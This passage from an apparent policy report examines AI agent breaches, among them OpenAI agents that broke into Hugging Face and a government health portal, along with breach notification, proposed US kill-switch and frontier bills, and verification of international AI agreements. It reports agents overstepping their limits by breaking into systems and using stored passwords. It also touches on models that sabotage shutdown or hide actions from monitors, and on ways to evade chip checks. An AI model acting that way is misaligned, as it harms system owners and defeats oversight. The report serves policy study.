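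OpenAI also had no settled rule about whom to tell. Kwon told the hearing that the company had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary notices. Its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he apologized and concluded that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information.

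Existing laws often make the victim of a breach responsible for reporting it. In September, Spain's data protection agency was investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent had allegedly accessed personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). Under EU law, an organisation that controls personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator after it learns of a breach. A similar duty would not have helped in the Medicare case, because the portal apparently exposed no personal data and the agency didn't know about the breach. Only the developer knew, and it treated notification as voluntary.

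On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that officials "consider" compulsory, time-limited reporting. The recommendations create no duty yet and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Headlines such as CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) therefore made the change sound more immediate than it was. Albanese expects national AI standards, due by the end of the year, to set out how companies must report.

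The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Prosecutors would need to show that a company had taken too little care, but not that anyone wanted the break-in. However, OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own old records, and a company that expects prosecution has less reason to search. The government's answer is to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. That protection will have to be generous enough to make searching worthwhile, without excusing companies that neglected obvious safeguards.

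OpenAI's practice has improved. Kwon said an alarm now goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that this let the company alert New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had acted against the company's intentions. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, which cost more than $500,000 a day. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches between them, though many of these may be trivial.

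### Do tests resemble ordinary use?

The Hugging Face test made a break-in unusually likely. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and allowed them very large amounts of reasoning. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In a test designed after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT.

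That is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it itself, and even a low rate adds up over thousands of tasks.

The Medicare agent had a much more ordinary assignment, gathering figures on medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one government health body, it turned to another. Its behaviour shows that an agent can break into a system without being assigned to attack anything, but not how often a customer's agent would do the same, because this one lacked the usual safeguards.

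Reports from workplaces describe smaller failures. NordLayer found a coding assistant that had sent company passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks, according to TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*. In another case, an employee asked an assistant for another way to reach documents that its official connection blocked, and the assistant confirmed that the workaround worked. A person started that breach, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own workarounds. NordLayer's expert argues that companies have rules but that these don't reach their agents. This suggests that unclear instructions are part of the problem in offices. NordLayer sells security products, so it has a reason to publicise such cases.

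A small number of reports of agents breaking rules in ordinary use would be weak evidence that such use is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic could search enormous records of what their models had done, but many businesses keep no comparable records. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, told ITPro that without good monitoring, a company's agents could be misbehaving unnoticed.

Criminals who deliberately use agents are a different problem, because they ignore laws that clearly forbid their conduct. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN about an unnamed company where agents stole data and encrypted the files within 14 minutes. Staff took about four and a half hours to notice, according to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026). Nobody has independently verified his account. If it is accurate, even a one-hour reporting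 deadline would have been too late to prevent the damage.

### Tests and notification under the breaker rule

OpenAI's agents reached datasets, credentials and health statistics, but no breakers or pumps. The attacker who used Claude in Monterrey came closer to industrial equipment, but the attempt failed at a login page. We therefore can't tell from the 2026 cases how often an agent would misuse a control system, but they reveal two gaps that a regulator could close in the breaker rule.

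The specification covers any command that an AI system's account sends to a listed device, whatever the purpose, but a distributor might reasonably ask to exempt trials. If trials were exempt and the distributor's simulator had a forgotten connection to the live network, an unapproved command could reach a real breaker without breaking the rule. An exemption should apply only to equipment that cannot reach any listed device, and the distributor should have to prove this before the trial starts.

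The other concerns notification, which the specification does not cover. A regulator could require anyone who suspects that an AI system has changed a listed device without approval to tell the device's owner at once and the regulator within a day, even if the facts are incomplete. The duty should bind the agent's developer as well as the distributor, because in Australia only the developer knew. The one-day limit is arbitrary, though OpenAI's notice to New South Wales suggests that two days is already feasible. The owner also needs a phone number that somebody answers at night, since a crew could be working on the line before anyone opens an email.

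## Can a government order an AI system to be stopped?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people connected, so it cut off everybody, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. A government can therefore already stop a model, though the effect here went far beyond the order.

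Legislators can avoid this by requiring companies to build and maintain a means of enforcement, as well as forbidding certain conduct. The SEC did this in 2010 by requiring stockbrokers to check orders automatically. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would do something similar for the largest AI models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

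### Which companies, and which controls

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties only if it offers such a system to outsiders, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The electricity distributor would have no duties because it only uses a model. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, so the thresholds could change without a vote in Congress.

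CISA's rules would have to make each covered company keep the ability to:

- stop the model from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the model down

The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring these. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Lieu's office, presents some of them as firm requirements, as does Anadolu Agency's report. In a control room, a company that could switch off a model's use of outside tools could stop the distributor's agent from sending commands while still letting it draft switching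 plans. A company with only the four compulsory controls might be unable to switch off tool use separately.

The bill also does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown, so a company could have a control that fails when it is needed, as Knight Capital's trading limit did. CISA could investigate and demand documents at any time, but inspection becomes compulsory only after an emergency order.

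### From an incident to an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A model causes such an incident if it sabotages an instruction to shut down or hides its actions from a monitoring system. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. So does a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One of the bill's examples is a model that disobeys instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure, with no minimum harm required.

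The procedure would run as follows:

1. The company reports the incident to the Secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.
3. The company acts as soon as practicable. It preserves the model's parameters and operating records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
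4. Officials verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary also reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must comply in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

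A company that breaks the Act could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it defies an emergency order. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so each day of defiance could cost it two weeks' revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year from a model takes in about $137 million a day, so it might find the fine cheaper than a full shutdown. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to sue, which may be the stronger threat against the largest developers.

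None of this is law. PolicyRisk's tracking page for the bill, *AI Kill Switch Act*, listed twelve cosponsors in October, two of them Republicans, and no votes. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it. In early December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which AI ideas could make it into a final law.

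### What stops in the control room

Suppose that one night the distributor's agent finds an engineer's stored password and uses her account to open breaker 14, despite instructions to wait for approval. An alarm alerts staff that a breaker has moved without a matching approval, and within minutes they lock the agent out and close the breaker, before any federal official has heard about it.

The agent has probably caused a covered incident, since it disobeyed its operator at a critical facility. The company hosting the model could object that the agent was still pursuing the distributor's goal of restoring power, though by a forbidden method. That company is responsible for reporting, and it may not know that a breaker moved. The distributor knows, but the bill doesn't require it to tell anyone, and if it doesn't, the 15-day period may never begin.

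The bill would not enforce the breaker rule. If the control-room manager had told the agent to switch breakers unattended all night, every command would have broken the rule, but the agent would have done what its operator wanted. The Secretary would have no covered incident to act on unless the consequences were grave enough. An accident that killed a repair crew of three would fall below the threshold of ten deaths.

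Suppose agents at several utilities have started using stored passwords, and the Secretary orders the company to shut the model down. The agent's software in the control room keeps running but gets no responses from the model. The breakers stay where they are, and the relays and the gateway keep working. If the shutdown interrupted the agent halfway through a plan, an engineer would have to finish it.

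As with a one-way gateway, the transformers' automatic equipment would take over the small voltage adjustments, but engineers would have to write the day's 30 switching plans by hand. At 20 minutes a plan, that would take ten hours, compared with an hour and a half to approve the agent's drafts. Every other distributor using the same model would lose its agent at the same time, perhaps during the same storm. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised this continuity problem for businesses in general.

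The bill does little to address the disruption that an order to stop an AI system could cause. When CISA writes its rules, it must consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the company has to warn users only "to the extent practicable", with no minimum notice. A better order would suspend only the accounts involved, or only the use of the model to send commands to control equipment. Whatever Congress does, the distributor should also be able to work without the model, because an outage at the provider would have the same effect as an order.

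### Incidents the bill would miss

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill, began inside a test. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems the breach caused, while Anadolu Agency doubts that the breach itself would have activated the law. Lawyers could argue either way. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has reached another company's servers has left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the exemption might still apply. Legislators could settle this by ending the exemption as soon as a system reaches any computer outside the test.

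The same breach involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A company can't earn $500 million from a model it doesn't sell, so the most advanced models could fall outside the bill during the months when only their developer uses them. OpenAI sold access to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an order could have covered that one.

Open-weight models are a harder problem because a developer that publishes a model's parameters and also sells a hosted version could shut down its own service but not the copies on other people's machines. Under a strict reading, the duty to keep the ability to "shut down such technology" might be impossible to meet, and the bill would in effect stop large companies from publishing their strongest models. A looser reading would cover only the hosted version and leave the copies running. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies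 make parameters available, so the choice between these readings would fall to CISA and could decide the future of large open models in the United States. An electricity distributor that runs a downloaded model in its own control centre would be out of reach under either reading.

Most of the 2003 blackout unfolded within minutes, while the bill allows 15 days for a report and sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision. An order could stop a fault from recurring elsewhere, but the first utility would have to protect itself. The Secretary also can't issue an emergency order on a warning alone, because the bill requires that an incident has already happened. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the sponsors' announcement that the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But credible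 risk appears in the text only among the things CISA must consider when it decides which controls companies should keep.

A switch is also useful only if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any point in July, but it didn't realise they were responsible for the break-in until six days later.

### Abuse, complacency and competition

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, sets out the main objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks officials are very unlikely to use such a law fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He is surely right about faults that develop in minutes, but officials would have enough time to stop a model that misbehaves for weeks.

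He worries most about abuse. A government that can switch off an information system can switch off speech, and he sees problems under the First Amendment, which protects free expression. Fear of such concentrated power helped to defeat a proposal for an "internet kill switch" in 2010. The bill's safeguards include the need for an incident, a report to Congress and court review. The government also would not hold the switch itself, since each company would carry out the order. But an order has no expiry date, and the company must obey while it appeals. Companies would also have to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break their terms of service, which is a low standard for a power that could silence someone.

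The sponsors can reply that officials have already used less suitable powers to shut down two models. Rep. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. A dedicated law with a defined trigger and a route to court would be an improvement only if officials used it instead of the older powers, and H.R. 9917 leaves the export controls in place.

Thierer also predicts "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirement and then stop trying to outdo each other. That could happen, but a minimum requirement does less harm where companies weren't already competing to exceed it, and Anthropic's trouble with nationality checks suggests that they weren't competing on narrow controls. In the sponsors' announcement, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues instead that developers who can monitor and stop their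 agents will win customers in riskier markets. Neither offers evidence. A utility that buys an agent would probably pay for a reliable way to stop it, but it also has reason to fear a switch that someone else can use without asking.

His last objection is that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so the bill would handicap American ones. He compares AI with commercial drones, where years of approvals in the United States let China dominate the market. The comparison is weak because H.R. 9917 requires no approval before a company releases a model. Keeping four controls would also probably cost little for a company with $500 million in revenue, which already runs its model on computers it can switch off. Customers abroad might still prefer a model that Washington can't turn off, especially after the June episode.

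### Laws that ask for evidence

Most other recent measures require developers to show what they are doing about risk. The weakest is the accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed with President Trump in September 2026. It is voluntary and relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to Associated Press. Trump calls the approach "self-policing". A signatory could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

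Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that it applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, which means practically every major developer in the world. An audit could show that a developer ignores its own safety procedures, but not that an electricity distributor in Chicago lets an AI agent switch breakers without supervision.

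Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act places on companies supplying general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. These companies must document their models, and those with the most powerful ones must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is the same as under the high-risk rules, so a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could owe 3% of it, or €1.5 billion. The Commission can use these powers without waiting for an incident, which is an advantage over H.R. 9917. But these duties don't require a company to build an off switch in advance. The Act's nearest equivalent is its requirement that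 people be able to stop high-risk systems, which doesn't apply to infrastructure until December 2027.

In the United States, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) takes a similar approach. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Larger companies would also need a yearly audit, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The very largest companies, of which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates there are roughly five, would have to hire a licensed verification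 organisation that reports at least every six months.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes limits that H.R. 9917 lacks. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and at a hearing the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Orders could cover a developer's internal use of an unreleased model, and the Secretary could act before any harm occurred.

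But the danger would have to be far greater, because an order requires an imminent risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An agent that opened one breaker without approval would rarely meet that test, though one about to black out a city in a heatwave might. This power would also be the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company facing an order from Homeland Security could therefore argue that only Commerce had the authority. Homeland Security would answer that its order responds to a past incident. Congress should settle this before either bill passes, since a dispute over authority would waste time in an emergency. Commerce would also need staff who understand the models, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely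 Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the act barely provides for them.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also before Congress, mainly sets a rule. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September. It would forbid the release of AI superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The bill would therefore forbid systems that a kill switch might fail to stop.

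| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly sets | Effect on the distributor's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | A duty to build a mechanism | The model's provider could have to cut it off after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; Trahan is revising it | A duty to show evidence, with a power to stop models | It could lose its model if a catastrophe were imminent |
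| European Commission's powers | In force since August 2026 | A duty to show evidence, with a power to stop models | It could lose its model if the Commission restricted or withdrew it |
| Illinois's audit law | Signed; audits start in 2028 | A duty to show evidence | None directly |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | A promise to show evidence | None directly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | A rule | None, unless its model met the definition |

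### Federal bills and state rules

The Illinois audits may never start, because the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning openness about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary lists the Illinois law and similar ones in California and New York as targets. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, the sponsors argue that developers need one national standard rather than a patchwork of state rules.

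Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Lieu also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

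A state breaker rule would probably be safe under either version of the bill. The original bill preserves state rules on how businesses deploy and use AI, and the breaker rule binds the distributor that connects the agent to the grid. A state law requiring the model's developer to prove that its agents wait for approval would be at greater risk, because a court might treat it as a duty to show evidence about a frontier model.

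## Could rival states check that each other keeps a ban?

The United States can legally require an American company to shut down its model, but the United States and China can't enforce their laws on each other's militaries. If the two governments promised to keep AI agents out of each other's power grids, each would want evidence that the other was keeping its word. Collecting that evidence is what diplomats call verification.

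The evidence needed depends on what the countries promised. If both agreed to apply the breaker rule at home, each would have to show that a person had approved every switching operation an AI agent carried out, across thousands of substations. If they agreed only not to attack, each would have to show that it had launched no attacks, which leaves no record to inspect. Either way, the evidence must be hard to fake. It must also rarely point to an innocent state, because a false accusation between two nuclear powers could do more harm than a missed breach.

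### Why states resist inspection

To check the breaker rule, foreign inspectors would have to read control-room logs. Those logs would also give them information useful for an attack, including which substations supply an air base, how quickly engineers respond at night, and which old controllers accept any command.

Inspections could also expose AI companies' secrets. An inspector may need a model's parameters or training data to find out what it can do or how its developer trained it, and competitors in the inspector's country would want both. The Future Society reports that the London participants expected companies to cite trade secrecy even when people contested a decision that an AI system had influenced. Companies would resist a foreign inspector at least as strongly. The participants also expected governments to cite national security and settle for superficial human oversight.

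Sovereignty matters most when a check comes with a power to punish. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to build checks into AI chips, including some that would let an authority disable a chip remotely. The United States and a few allies dominate the production of advanced chips, so this power would give them leverage over every country that imports the chips. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for many proposed AI treaties, inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and can't switch off a reactor remotely.

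### Checks built into AI chips

Most proposals for verification concentrate on chips because large training runs need thousands of them, the chips use a lot of electricity, and few factories can make the best ones. Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms by readiness, from those governments could use now to those that exist only as ideas. The ratings reflect one author's reading of published work, and secret research may have gone further.

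A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a built-in key and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years, according to estimates that Ansari cites. An owner who extracted the key could still have a different device answer from the permitted country.

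Metering means counting the operations a chip performs, which would show whether a training run had stayed under an agreed limit. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security circuits spread across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down until an authority renews it. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of them would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against physical attacks.
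- One extra processor in a sealed case, which watches everything that enters and leaves the chip. This is easier to protect, but nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.
- The performance counters that chips already have. This is the cheapest design and the weakest, because engineers built the counters for finding faults and the chip's own control software can reach them.

Attested records would let a developer prove something about its work without showing the work. Some chips have a protected area that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The chip can sign a statement of which program ran there, and an inspector can check the signature. Ansari found that on AI chips this worked for only one chip at a time, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would remove the limit. In a related method, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during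 training, and inspectors rerun the training between a few of them to see whether one copy leads to the next.

| Mechanism | What it can show | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat monitoring | Where large data centres are | Usable now for rough detection | Climate simulations look similar |
| On-site inspection | What is in a building on the day | Usable now | Needs many inspectors and the host's consent |
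| Chip registry | Who should have which chips | Near-term | Smuggling, false records |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | Stolen keys |
| Metering | How much computing a chip did | Needs research | Splitting a run into small parts |
| Attested records | Which program a chip ran | Needs research for use between states | Physical attacks on the chip |
| Records of training | How a model came about | Needs research | No proof yet that the method is secure |
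| Off-switch in the chip | Nothing, but it can stop the chip | Needs research | Importing states may refuse it |
| Joint approval of training runs | That all parties agreed to a run | Speculative | No prototype |

Splitting a training run into smaller jobs is a serious problem for any limit on computing. According to a study Ansari cites, BLOOM, an openly published language model, could in theory have been trained as 58 separate jobs, each small enough to escape notice. Developers can also train over ordinary internet connections, and small companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters that way. These models are far smaller than the strongest ones, but the methods are improving.

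A state with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits. Doing this to thousands of individual chips would be impractical, so Ansari considers a hidden flaw introduced at the factory the greater danger. The review argues that chips need not be tamper-proof, provided that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find later. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least ready. Ansari estimates that they need six to eight years or more of development and production. Cheaper training, training across many sites and the spread of chip production may make them much less useful sometime between 2032 and 2036. Work started now might therefore finish just in time or too late. Reuel and colleagues list verifying chip location and computing work among the field's open problems, and warn that many of the tools they discuss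 are still hypothetical.

### Cryptographic commitments

The London participants strongly agreed on a different technique, the cryptographic commitment. It lets someone fix the contents of a document on a given day without revealing them. They wanted developers to use it before releasing a model, to record its training, capabilities and limits, so that nobody could quietly rewrite the record later. It could also protect logs:

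1. On 3 March a company in country A saves a log, *m*, of every command its models sent to outside computers that day.
2. It picks a long random number, *r*, and runs both through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters. The result is C = H(*r*, *m*).
3. It publishes C and keeps *r* and *m* private.
4. In April country B traces a blackout to a command that arrived on 3 March, and asks for that day's log.
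5. The company hands over *r* and *m*. Investigators from country B compute H(*r*, *m*) and compare it with the published C.

If a single character of the log has changed, the two strings will almost certainly differ completely. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second log that gives the same string. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the log could only contain "no attack" or "attack", anyone could hash both phrases and see which one matched. The company can also arrange its hashes so that it can reveal one hour of the log and keep the rest secret, which makes the request easier to accept.

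A commitment proves that a document hasn't changed, but not that it was true when written. The company could leave the attack out of the log from the start, or run the agent on a machine that keeps no log. Either is harder than editing a file after an accusation, because the company has to decide what to hide before it knows what the other side will ask.

### Would a chip reveal an attack on a grid?

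An attack needs little computing. If an agent processes 10 million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) while breaking into a control network, and its model needs 10¹³ operations per token, the whole attack takes 10²⁰ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is 100,000 times as many. One modern chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could finish the attack in just over a day. A meter set to detect large training runs would therefore miss the attack, and lowering the threshold enough to detect it would also flag a vast amount of ordinary office work.

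A location check would be no more useful, because a chip can be exactly where its owner declared it and still be used either to translate letters or to attack a power grid. Anyone can also copy an open-weight model to chips that no treaty covers. Ansari points out that nearly all the proposals concern training, and that researchers had not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing the computing used to run models. A limit on training might slow the spread of models that are good at hacking, but it would be a separate agreement from a ban on autonomous control of infrastructure.

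Better evidence comes from the victim and the company hosting the model. The victim has records of which commands arrived, from which address and with which password, and perhaps a copy of the malicious software. The company may have the agent's instructions and written reasoning. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's side identified the attacker, but OpenAI had no wish to hide the attack. An intelligence agency running its own model would offer no such records.

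Without cooperation, investigators have to work from traces such as reused code, rented servers and intercepted messages. They can succeed, but slowly. In October 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over operations that included the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. Russia denied involvement. Attackers can also plant false clues. The software used to disrupt the 2018 Winter Olympics was made to resemble North Korean work. Even a correct attribution may not show whether an AI agent or an officer chose which breaker to open, because the command looks the same on the victim's network.

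A joint investigation could combine evidence from the state that was harmed and the state under suspicion. Under international civil aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the country that built the aircraft may send a representative. After a blackout, investigators from both states and a neutral country could compare the victim's records with the sealed logs for the same minutes. An agreement could oblige each state to make its companies keep such logs and open them on request. It could also let the other states treat a refusal as evidence, though not proof, of guilt.

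### How checking shaped three treaties

In the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the atmosphere, partly by their radioactive debris, but could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 they had reduced their demand to seven visits a year. The Soviet government, which suspected the visits were a cover for spying, offered no more than three.

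The treaty that the three countries signed that August bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It needed no inspectors because each side could watch the other with its own instruments. The superpowers continued to test underground for more than 25 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it set up no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The ban is also hard to check because a laboratory can grow the same bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, signed it, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat,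 and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Countries later negotiated a system of inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, wrote the ban and the procedures for checking it together. The treaty sorts chemicals into lists by their danger and their ordinary uses. Factories that make more than a set amount of a listed chemical must declare it, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site at short notice. The host may protect its secrets by covering equipment and switching off computers unrelated to the inspection.

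Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, the last of which, in the United States, was gone by 2023. Syria joined in 2013, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspections work best on what a state has declared, and demanding a challenge inspection takes political courage.

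A grid agreement modeled on the 1963 test ban treaty would cover only breaches that the victim can detect. The victim can see a blackout or a wrecked transformer but cannot tell whether a person approved the attack, so the agreement would forbid attacks on civilian grids whether an AI agent or a person carried them out. The breaker rule is more like a ban on underground tests. Breaking it leaves no trace abroad, so each country's own regulator would have to check compliance.

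### Should the line or the means come first?

In 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the UN on a voluntary norm that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through unlawful cyber operations. That December, a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine. The norm did not provide for investigations, and the attack had no consequences under it.

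David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, thinks red lines are valuable only if they are enforced. He argues that when people cross one without consequence, the next carries less weight. He fears that if a chemical attack made with the help of AI killed dozens of people, the public would see it as one more crossed line rather than an obvious emergency. He considers drawing more lines without a way to enforce them unhelpful at best, and thinks governments should instead acquire the ability to monitor AI systems and shut them down if they later decide they must. He doesn't think better chips would be enough without political enforcement.

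The opposite argument is that nobody pays for monitoring instruments until there is a rule to check. The nuclear test-ban talks began before anyone could reliably detect small underground explosions, and the dispute over detection led the United States to spend heavily on seismology. By 1996 negotiators could include a worldwide network of monitoring stations in a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The network was still unfinished in 2006 when it detected North Korea's first test. But the treaty has never entered into force, which suggests that good instruments don't create the political will that Manheim finds missing.

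Ansari is closer to Manheim on rules that depend on unfinished technology, and wants governments to fund the research before legislating as if it had succeeded. But the review recommends starting now with domestic rules that existing tools can support, and with agreement on common standards for chip registries. The London participants likewise preferred to build safeguards into public purchasing, financing and sector rules before attempting an ambitious treaty.

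The three treaties suggest that the choice between the two views should depend on how easily states can detect a breach. States can agree on a ban before they have inspectors if breaches are easy to detect, as atmospheric nuclear tests were. But when breaches stay hidden, a ban without checks can mislead the states that obey it, as the biological weapons ban did. A ban on attacking grids could therefore come before inspections, with a duty to keep sealed logs. The IDAIS scientists' proposed ban on the mere ability to carry out damaging cyberattacks should wait, because only tests of the model itself could reveal a breach. Manheim's objection still applies to the ban on attacks if the victim identifies the attacker and other states do nothing.

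### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

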